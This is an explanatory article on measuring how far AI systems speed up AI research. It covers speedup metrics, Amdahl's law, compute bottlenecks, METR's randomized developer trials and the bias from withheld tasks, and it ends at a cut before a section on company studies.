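# Measuring how much AI systems speed up AI research

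## What it means for AI to speed up AI research

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building better AI systems. It includes the ideas, code, experiments, training runs, data and evaluations that lead from one model to the next. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now delegate much of this work to their own models, and researchers inside and outside those companies have tried to measure how much faster this makes it. Their estimates range from a slowdown to a fourfold gain. They differ partly because the studies cover different people, tasks and models, and partly because "faster" can refer to several quantities, which can differ fivefold for the same person in the same week.

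### What the work consists of

There is no widely accepted breakdown of AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, held in July 2025. Its breakdown starts with two job titles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, and build datasets and training environments. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with engineering. One company employee there described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

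In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) instead follow a project from choosing ideas through designing and running experiments to analysing the results. They point out that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and hardly cover choosing ideas. The two groups also differ on what counts as AI R&D. Toner and colleagues include the design of better chips, while Chan and colleagues include research on safety and security. Any figure for "the share of AI R&D that AI does" depends on choices like these.

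### Why the pace matters

Unlike most products of research, an AI system can do some of the research that leads to its successor. If a new model does part of that work faster than people could, the next model arrives sooner or turns out better, takes over more of the work, and brings forward the model after that. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make this argument for software alone, because improved software can be used in research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. If each round made the next one quicker, years of progress could fit into months or less, which is what they mean by an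 intelligence explosion.

The paper appeared in September 2026 with 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It lists four frictions: good ideas get harder to find as research goes on, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps take time, such as a three-month training run.

The effect of the first friction depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times the quality of AI software doubles when research effort doubles once. Under full automation, better software amounts to more researchers, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. The paper relies on 2025 work by Ho and Whitfill, which gives central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. Using the average of those estimates and assuming no other bottleneck,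 Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. This result depends heavily on r, which is uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three subfields extend well below 1. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so the estimates may credit software with some gains that came from hardware.

Some people therefore want the law to limit how far AI systems may carry out AI research. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider measures short of a ban: conditions on continued development, limits on how much capabilities may grow within a given period, and ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. Such rules need something to measure, and they concede that defining an intelligence explosion precisely is left for future work. Agreeing on what the evidence shows may also be difficult. At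 a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, participants broadly agreed that an explosion was possible, but those who expected one and those who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other side.

### Four quantities that people confuse

*Task speedup* compares two times for the same task:

task speedup = time without AI ÷ time with AI

A bug that would take six hours to fix by hand and takes two hours with an AI agent gives a task speedup of 3. Nobody fixes the same bug twice, so one of the two times has to be an estimate. Every speedup figure therefore depends on a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without AI. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated speedups from 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have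 taken an experienced engineer without AI tools. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true gain, because people tend to give agents the tasks that agents do well, and the transcripts therefore overrepresent those tasks.

*Output uplift* looks at a period of work rather than a task:

output uplift = output with AI ÷ output without AI, in the same period

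If a team finishes fifteen experiments in a quarter and would have finished ten without AI, the uplift is 1.5. The usefulness of this figure depends on the unit of output, since fifteen trivial experiments may be worth less than ten good ones.

*Automation share* concerns who does the work:

automation share = AI R&D work that AI does or leads ÷ all AI R&D work

If AI leads 60 of a team's 200 pieces of work, the team's automation share is 30%. That share alone doesn't show how much faster the team works. If people take as long to check the 60 pieces as they would have taken to do them, the team gets no uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly argues that a company whose AI systems do 90% of the work may gain far less than one whose staff all work ten times faster.

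*Progress multiplier* leaves the office altogether and compares the models that come out:

progress multiplier = rate of capability improvement now ÷ rate in a stated earlier period

METR tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete. According to Chan and colleagues, that length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months. By this measure, the progress multiplier is 7 ÷ 3, or about 2.3. Bigger training runs, new training methods and more staff would all raise this multiplier, with or without help from AI, so it can't be used to isolate AI's contribution. Most readers want to know the *AI-attributable multiplier*, the progress multiplier that the use of AI in research would produce alone, but nobody can observe it directly.

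### Amdahl's law

The output uplift from a task speedup depends on how much of the job is sped up. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, stated this principle in 1967. The essay *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* explains it with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying ready-cut vegetables reduces the chopping to one minute, a fifteenfold speedup, but dinner still takes 46 minutes instead of 60, so the cook is only 1.3 times as fast overall.

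The general formula takes three steps. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let f be the fraction of it that AI can speed up, by a factor s. That fraction now takes f/s. The rest takes 1 − f, as before. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speedup S:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a researcher spends half the working week on code (f = 0.5) and a coding agent makes that half ten times faster (s = 10), the overall speedup is S = 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, S would be 1 / 0.5 = 2, so no coding agent could make this researcher more than twice as fast by speeding up coding alone.

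Forecasters apply the same reasoning to AI R&D as a whole. The post *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction* gives an example with 200 research activities, where AI is vastly better than people at 150, moderately better at 40 and not much help with 10. If those last 10 make up at least 1% of the workload, progress can be at most 100 times faster. The post notes that this is too simple, since an AI that chose excellent experiments could make up for slow execution by running fewer experiments. The cap also holds only if the remaining 1% of the work continues at its old pace.

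### When people shift to the cheaper work

Amdahl's formula assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, people write more code when it takes less time. In a note on this effect, METR (2026) imagines a software engineer who divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for review. Each document or pull request takes an hour. Then AI halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, but now produces eight pull requests instead of four.

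The measured speedup depends on which day's work we compare. The old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, would now take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 33%. The new day's work, four documents and eight pull requests, would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, a speedup of 50%. The value of the engineer's output should have grown by between 33% and 50%, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR assumes for illustration, it grew by 41%.

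The choice between these measures hardly affects the result when speedups are small, but largely determines it when they are large. The last row of the table below applies METR's reasoning to the researcher who codes ten times faster.

| Coding becomes | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 times faster | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
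| 10 times faster | 1.82 | 3.16 | 5.5 |

The old-tasks column follows Amdahl's law, and the ceiling of 2 applies only to that column. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the underlying model, in which a person with limited time chooses how much of each task to do to get the most value. METR traces the ordering of the three columns to a long-established result in price index theory, that a fixed shopping basket understates what people gain when some goods get cheaper.

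A single formula connects the cases. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, writes the uplift as

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

where β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g is the speedup per hour of coding, and σ measures how easily code can replace other research work. At σ = 0 it cannot replace it at all, like a left shoe without a right one, and the formula turns into Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1 the formula becomes g^β, which for a tenfold speedup and β = 0.5 gives the 3.16 in the table. The case σ = 0 looks too strict for AI companies, because under it a researcher's output of code could at most double. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in code per person, from which Kwa infers an uplift of about 2.8, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement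 of the true productivity gain".

All this assumes that people know what helps them. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about as much, and people with such mistaken beliefs will spend time on the wrong things. Even well-informed people use AI for work that they would never have thought worth doing without it. METR calls these "Cadillac tasks". Kwa mentions a diagram of all the dependencies in a project and a web page for following long agent runs, which are nice to have and would take weeks to make by hand, but add little to the research. The speedup measured on such tasks can be enormous.

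People also make the opposite mistake of applying a speedup on the new tasks to the old ones. METR criticizes a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory on these grounds. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used the chatbot Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. They concluded that productivity would rise by roughly 17%. But a category such as "translate written materials" contains many different jobs. People may bring only the easy paragraphs to Claude, and the fivefold speedup on those paragraphs is weak evidence about the rest of the category.

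### Computing power as a second input

Research output depends on more than labour. To find out whether an idea works, somebody has to train models with it, and the chips for that are scarce. A common way to write this down is

R = L^a × C^(1−a)

where R is research output, L is effective labour, C is the computing power available for experiments, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much labour counts. All three quantities are relative to a starting point of 1. Economists know this as a Cobb-Douglas function.

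Suppose AI makes labour four times as effective while computing power stays the same. With a = 0.5, R = 4^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2, so research only doubles. To double it again, labour would have to become sixteen times as effective as at the start.

Redwood Research defines the gain in "effective labour" from AI as the factor by which everyone at the company would have to speed up, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding, for the company to be just as well off without AI. Hiring the same multiple of people would be worth much less, because many of them would be waiting for each other. Redwood Research's guess for the exponent a is 0.55, which turns a fourfold gain in labour into about 2.15 times as much research. It also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give about 1.5 and 2.6 times as much.

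There is little data to narrow down the exponent on labour. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that if a company spends its money efficiently, the exponent on an input equals that input's share of the research budget. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at around a third of the cost of training models. Taken at face value, that estimate would mean that four times the labour yields only 1.6 times the research. The formula may also overstate the gains from extra labour, because it sets no limit on how far labour can make up for missing chips. Attempts to measure how far labour can replace experiments have so far been inconclusive.

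AI progress speeds up less than research does. Redwood Research estimates that about two thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not enlarge. Its fourfold gain in labour therefore makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. The tenfold coding speedup has a smaller effect. If all research staff had it, their labour would become 1.8 to 3.2 times as effective, depending on how much they shifted their work. At a = 0.5, research would then go 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast, and progress 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast.

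These calculations hold computing power constant to isolate the effect of AI. Kwa estimates that computing power in practice triples each year, which is enough to multiply total research input by about 1.6 annually even if labour doesn't change. A company's progress can therefore speed up for reasons unrelated to its coding agents.

### Two yardsticks for AI capabilities

Calculating a progress multiplier requires a scale for measuring how much models improve. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. ECI points mean little by themselves, but one can translate them into computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a gain of about 15 points.

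They also use the index to ask whether the feedback loop already sustains itself, so that progress would accelerate even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They roughly calculate that this would require each additional point on the index to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. That figure seems to be rising, and it relies largely on engineers' self-reports.

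METR's time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then runs the model on the same tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* explains that a logistic curve is fitted to the model's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes. METR also reports horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. The tasks are tidier than real research because a computer can score all of them and none involves other agents, so a model with a horizon of a full working day may still fail at an afternoon's work that depends on knowing what colleagues want.

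### From inputs to better models

Existing measures apply to different stages of AI research. The inputs are staff, computing power and AI agents. People and agents then complete tasks, and this work produces better models and, with them, the agents for the next round.

| Link in the chain | Kinds of measure |
|---|---|
| Inputs: agents, compute, staff | Success rates of agents on research tasks; headcount; division of computing power; share of spending that goes to compute |
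| Process: tasks done | Randomized trials; field studies of whole companies; code counts; staff surveys; ratings of the share of work AI does |
| Outputs: better models | ECI; time horizon; compute needed to reach a given level of performance; outside assessments of the pace of progress |

Success rates belong in the first row, even though the tasks are often pieces of research, because the rates show what an agent could do for a company. Chan and colleagues therefore class them as a leading indicator of automation. The time horizon belongs in two places because the model that one training run produces is the agent that works on the next.

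Measures further along the chain are closer to what people worry about, but the causes of the changes they record are harder to identify. A randomized trial can tie a change in speed to AI, but it can't show whether the next model will be better. An index of model capabilities records the improvement without separating the effects of AI assistance, extra chips and human ingenuity. Amdahl's law and the compute formula describe what lies between these two measures. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that companies need more and more automation just to keep up the current pace as research gets harder. In that case, code counts and automation shares could rise every year while the models improved no faster than before.

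## METR's randomized trials with experienced developers

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, so they don't have to guess how long the work would have taken otherwise. METR has run two such trials with experienced developers. In the early-2025 trial, tasks took longer when developers could use AI. In the follow-up, which began in August 2025, tasks took somewhat less time with AI, but by then so many developers disliked working without it that METR no longer trusted the results. Both trials measured time per task in software engineering, which is only one part of AI R&D.

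### How the early-2025 trial worked

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial with 16 developers that ran from February to June 2025. All contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and had made 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects had high standards for contributions and were on average about ten years old, with 1.1 million lines of code.

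METR wanted real work because several earlier experiments had used artificial exercises. In one of them, programmers wrote a very basic web server and were 56% faster with AI. That is an easy case for a language model, which has probably seen many such servers in training. In METR's trial, each task went through five steps:

1. The developer listed real work for the project, such as bug fixes and new features, and where possible split up anything that would take more than two hours.
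2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and how long without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and submitted it to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it.
5. The developer reported the time spent, including time on changes that the reviewer asked for.

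On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average.

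AI makes it easy to write longer code or split one job into several, so the number of lines or submissions can rise without any more work getting done. METR's trial left much less room for this distortion because developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it.

### From coin flips to an estimate

A trial can estimate the average counterfactual for a large group of tasks, though not the counterfactual for any single task. Because a coin flip doesn't depend on how hard a task is or how much the developer likes AI, over many flips the tasks with and without AI should be alike in everything except the use of AI. The average time without AI therefore shows roughly how long the other tasks would have taken by hand. Comparing enthusiasts with sceptics would not ensure this similarity, because the two groups may differ in skill or in the work they do.

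METR measured the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

If S is −50%, tasks take half as long with AI, and if S is +100% they take twice as long. The task speedup is 1/(1 + S).

With only 246 tasks, luck can still make one group harder than the other. In the raw data, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that these tasks were slightly harder to begin with. METR corrected for this with a regression, which in outline looks like this:

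log(T) = α + β × A + γ × log(F) + error

T is the time the task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The logarithms turn differences into ratios, so a half-hour overrun on a one-hour task counts as much as a two-hour overrun on a four-hour task. The coefficient β measures the effect of AI on tasks of equal forecast difficulty, and S = e^β − 1. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its outcome could not influence the forecasts.

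After this correction, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The task speedup was therefore 1/1.19, or about 0.84. The interval only just excludes zero, so the data are consistent with a slowdown anywhere from negligible to severe.

### What the developers believed

Nobody had predicted this result. METR had also collected forecasts from 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts, who knew the trial's design and could earn money for accuracy.

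| Source of the figure | Change in task time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After many hours of using the tools, they had hardly changed their minds, believing that such a task had taken them about 80 minutes. The trial's estimate was 119 minutes.

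The developers misjudged how much AI affected their speed, even though they could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated reasonably well with how long tasks actually took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without).

In Davison's *Does AI really make coding faster?*, an article on IBM's website, trial co-lead Nate Rush concedes that the trial does not fully explain this gap. The trial is still the best evidence that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect. METR knows of no other study that collected both self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

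### Why the tools slowed people down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found some evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear evidence either way for the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many explanations separately, so the evidence for any one cause is only suggestive.

METR staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analysed 84 hours of them, covering 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it, reading its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen.

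Much of what the AI produced was not good enough. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and did the task by hand. On tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

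The size and age of the projects probably made this worse. Developers reported that the tools edited unrelated parts of large files and put changes in the wrong places. Old projects also depend on unwritten knowledge. One developer knew that an odd-looking line had to stay because older data relied on it, but the model lacked this context, which was hard to explain in a prompt.

The developers' optimism about AI may have caused some of the slowdown. They were free to ignore the AI, so having it available should not have slowed them down if they had judged its usefulness correctly and cared only about speed. They kept using it because they thought it was helping. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and a person might reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring. That could explain why they used the tools so much, but not why they misjudged how the tools affected their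 speed.

Developers may also have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecasted hour of work, which could mean extra features and tests or wordier code. However, developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which suggests that extra work didn't cause the delay, although this relies on their own accounts.

Unfamiliar editors, forbidden AI use and weak models probably don't explain the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when using AI. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in the 54 recordings it checked, and most developers used models that were among the best at the time.

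### One participant's month

One of the 16 developers later published an account of his part in the trial. He maintains a program of about a million lines that reproduces much of a web browser. On weekends in March and April 2025, he spent about 31 hours on 19 tasks, using AI for nine of them. He had hardly used coding agents before, because his employer lets staff use only its own tools.

Two of his tasks with AI took much longer than he had planned. He had allowed half an hour to find out why some tests ran slowly, but it took more than four hours. Writing a large batch of new tests took over four hours instead of one. The agent did not copy the style of the tests in neighbouring folders, so he kept correcting it and rewriting his prompt. After a while it would produce three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong, and he had to start a new session. Another model kept generating arguments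 for a constant that does not exist in the current web standard.

He still enjoyed some of this work. Getting the agent to finish a repetitive job without his help felt like a game and was more interesting than typing nearly identical code. On the tasks without AI, he simply started the recording and wrote the code. This enjoyment may partly explain why developers felt faster than they were, since time seems to pass more quickly when work is absorbing.

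His account also shows that a single task is weak evidence. Without AI, he fixed one bug in 6 minutes when he had planned 20, and another job took 90 minutes instead of 60. Errors like these should mostly cancel out over 246 tasks, but not over 19.

### Objections to the early-2025 trial

METR randomized tasks rather than developers, so each of the 16 participants could have tasks in both conditions and serve as their own comparison. Differences in speed between developers therefore do little harm to the estimate, though critics of the trial often start with the number of participants. The confidence interval is so wide because it already reflects the small number of tasks.

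The trial is good evidence about whether AI slowed these particular people down, but weak evidence about anyone else. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, an outside reanalysis, treats the trial as one of many that researchers could have run with other people, projects and tools. One trial can't show how much the results of such trials would vary, so the reanalysis uses the variation found in collections of medical and economic trials, and also tries a deliberately vague assumption. Depending on the assumption, it puts the probability that AI slows people down on average across such settings between 66% and 79%. With the variation found in economics, the average effect could range from 55% less time to 193% more. That range is wide almost entirely because of the variation taken from other fields, but ignoring variation would mean assuming that every other group of programmers would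 have reacted in the same way.

A more specific objection is that the developers lacked practice with Cursor. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, and METR gave them only basic training. But the slowdown was similar for experienced Cursor users, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The participant with the browser project also doubted that inexperience was the main cause, because he found agents easy to learn. Still, 50 hours is about a week's work, and METR accepts that people with much more practice might have gained time.

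METR largely accepts the objection that the developers knew their code unusually well. People who have worked on the same code for five years already know most of what an assistant could tell them, and the slowdown in the trial was larger on tasks that developers knew well. Several developers found AI very useful on unfamiliar tasks. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change) for the first time and thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

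This matters for AI companies too, which have old, complicated code but also constantly produce short experimental scripts that no one expects to maintain. The 19% figure applies to people who knew their projects extremely well, working on one task at a time with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't describe either kind of work in general. Agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already often write the core of a solution for some of these projects without help, though they left out tests and documentation. Becker and colleagues took this as a sign that the result might soon be out of date.

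### The follow-up trial

METR began a new trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories, and METR again decided at random which ones they could do with AI. By then, many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work on a task for some time without supervision.

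| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

For the returning developers, the estimate moved from a slowdown to a speedup, which is consistent with better tools. But six of the original 16 did not return, and those who did may not be typical. Both confidence intervals from the follow-up also include zero.

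It is harder to explain why the new developers appeared to gain less from AI than the returning developers. METR had recruited them from a wider range of projects, including some small, new ones, where the early-2025 findings suggested that AI would help most. The difference may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely. The developers with the most to gain may also have chosen not to take part.

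METR doubted the data mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed," and that he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

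METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining. Because both the pay and the appeal of AI changed between the trials, nobody can say exactly how much of the reluctance came from each. Based on its interviews, METR believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more.

Some participants also told METR that they found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent ran. If a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent, does other work for 40 minutes while it runs, and then checks the result for ten minutes, the task takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Reporting the full hour overstates the working time threefold, which makes AI look slower than it is.

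### How withheld tasks bias the estimate

A trial can randomize only the tasks that developers submit. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would cut the time to 1.8 hours for six of them. For the other four, an agent would do almost everything, and the developer would need only half an hour each. If all ten were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, a large enough trial would measure the true average saving of 36%. But the developer doesn't want to risk doing the last four by hand, and so doesn't submit some of them.

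| Tasks submitted | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 20 | 12.8 | −36% |
| Eight, with two of the agent's best held back | 16 | 11.8 | −26% |
| Six, with all four held back | 12 | 10.8 | −10% |

In every row, tasks are assigned by fair coin flips and times are reported accurately, so the estimate falls from 36% to 10% only because of which tasks the developer chose to submit. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. The bias also grows as AI improves, because the tasks where AI saves the most time are the ones people least want to do by hand.

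Developers who don't take part bias the result in the same direction if they are the ones who gain most from AI. Unfinished tasks also do this if people give up mainly on long ones, because the tasks completed without AI are then shorter and working without AI looks faster than it is. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Unlike withheld tasks, abandoned tasks also undermine the random comparison, because developers drop them after learning whether they can use AI.

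METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speedup for these developers. It expects the bias to be limited because the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, but it called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup had grown since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, saying the same data suggest that newer models "cause material acceleration". That may well be right, but it rests as much on what developers told METR as on the measured times, which alone are compatible with no speedup.

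### Differences between tasks and developers

METR published the follow-up data, so others could look for signs of how large the hidden gains might be. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found an overall speedup of about 6% across all developers. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers could evidently tell to some extent where AI would help, which is why withholding tasks distorts the results so much.

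Developers differed from each other even more. In a model that gives each person a separate effect, the highest estimate for any developer was 25%. To gauge the selection effect, TFD assumed that the data lacked half of all tasks and developers, and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases observed. Under that assumption, the overall speedup would be about 20%.

TFD chose values that lean towards a high figure, settled on the one-hour threshold after some experimenting, and did not calculate any intervals. But 20% is not an upper limit. A task that takes two hours instead of twenty saves 90% of the time, and the submitted tasks tell us little about how common such savings are among the tasks developers kept back.

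### Measuring without a no-AI group

The follow-up shows why a comparison with no AI at all is getting harder to make. As AI gets better, working without it means losing more time, and fewer people are willing to do it. Even those who agree may choose different tasks than they normally would, because they know they might have to do any of them by hand. The tasks then represent neither the work they did before AI nor the work they do with it, so the trial doesn't measure the uplift on either.

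METR has considered several alternatives. Higher pay for a short, intensive trial might persuade more developers to work without AI. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would largely stop developers from choosing tasks strategically. But even more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would need many more developers to detect the same effect because they differ so much from one another. Analysing records of ordinary work, as METR did with its own staff's coding transcripts, doesn't require anyone to work without AI, but METR then has to guess how long the work would have taken without it.

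Surveys are even cheaper, but the early-2025 trial is a strong reason to distrust them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and PhD students, how much AI helped them. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR prefers the question about value because "Cadillac tasks", which people would not have done without AI, inflate the answers about speed.

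In retrospect, the median respondent estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the developers in METR's trial were measurably slower with it that same spring. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, since they come from different people and only the trial measured time. But METR saw other signs of exaggeration. It examined the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions, and was confident that the two whose published work it could check had both overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

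The sample may also lean towards people with strong views about AI, since only about 2% of those METR emailed responded. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, but like the refusals in the follow-up trial, it suggests that people value these tools highly, whether or not the tools save them as much time as they think. Self-reported gains have risen since. By the time of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model put their own gain at about twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

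Another option is to choose the tasks for the participants. The post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of about 50 tasks, each with an estimate of how long it would take a person without AI. Writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, for example, is estimated at 80 hours. Engineers would then do the tasks with each new model. If a task took an hour on average with AI, testing a model would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as AI research. The main weakness is that the estimates could be wrong. If the interpreter really takes 40 hours without AI, every speedup calculated from the estimate is twice as large as it should be. Comparisons between two models would still be valid, because the error affects both equally.

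METR's newest design relies entirely on such comparisons. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published at the end of November, every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved after eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast (8 ÷ 4.4).

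This design avoids several of the problems that spoiled the follow-up. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody can choose which tasks to hold back, and time spent waiting for an agent does not count. The task is also real AI R&D, unlike most work on open-source projects. But it is a single task whose result a computer can score, and agents tend to do well on such tasks. The models might differ much less at choosing a research question or making sense of a confusing result.

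The figure of 1.8 also can't be compared directly with the results of METR's earlier trials, because it measures the speedup from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, not the speedup from AI as a whole. Researchers could multiply several such comparisons together. If people worked 1.5 times as fast with a future model as with Fable 5, they would work about 2.7 times as fast as with Opus 4.6, provided the task remained a fair test of both steps. To calculate the total speedup, researchers would still need to know how much faster people are with Opus 4.6 than with no AI, so somebody would have to do the task without AI.

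## Studies of whole companies and code platforms

Software companies and code-hosting platforms keep records of what programmers produced before they had AI. Researchers can compare those records with later ones without asking anyone to give up AI, which makes much larger samples possible. Two studies from 2026 cover 802 developers at one company and more than 100,000 on GitHub. These developers chose when to use AI in their ordinary work, so the studies measure output uplift over months, whereas METR's trials measured task speedup on a list of jobs.

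Developers in both studies chose when to start using AI, so users and non-users may differ in other ways too. The studies therefore compare how each group's output changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from 20 to 30 pull requests a month after starting to use AI, while similar developers without AI go from 20 to 24. The first developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.2, so the estimated uplift is 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 1.25. This estimate is right only if both would have grown by the same factor without AI. Random assignment would make that likely, but these studies didn't use it, so the assumption needs separate justification.

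In randomized trials of earlier AI coding tools, people finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster. Autocomplete, which suggests code as a programmer types, raised productivity by about 26% in field experiments at companies. Unlike current coding agents, those tools could not work through a task on their own.

### A company that set out to double its output

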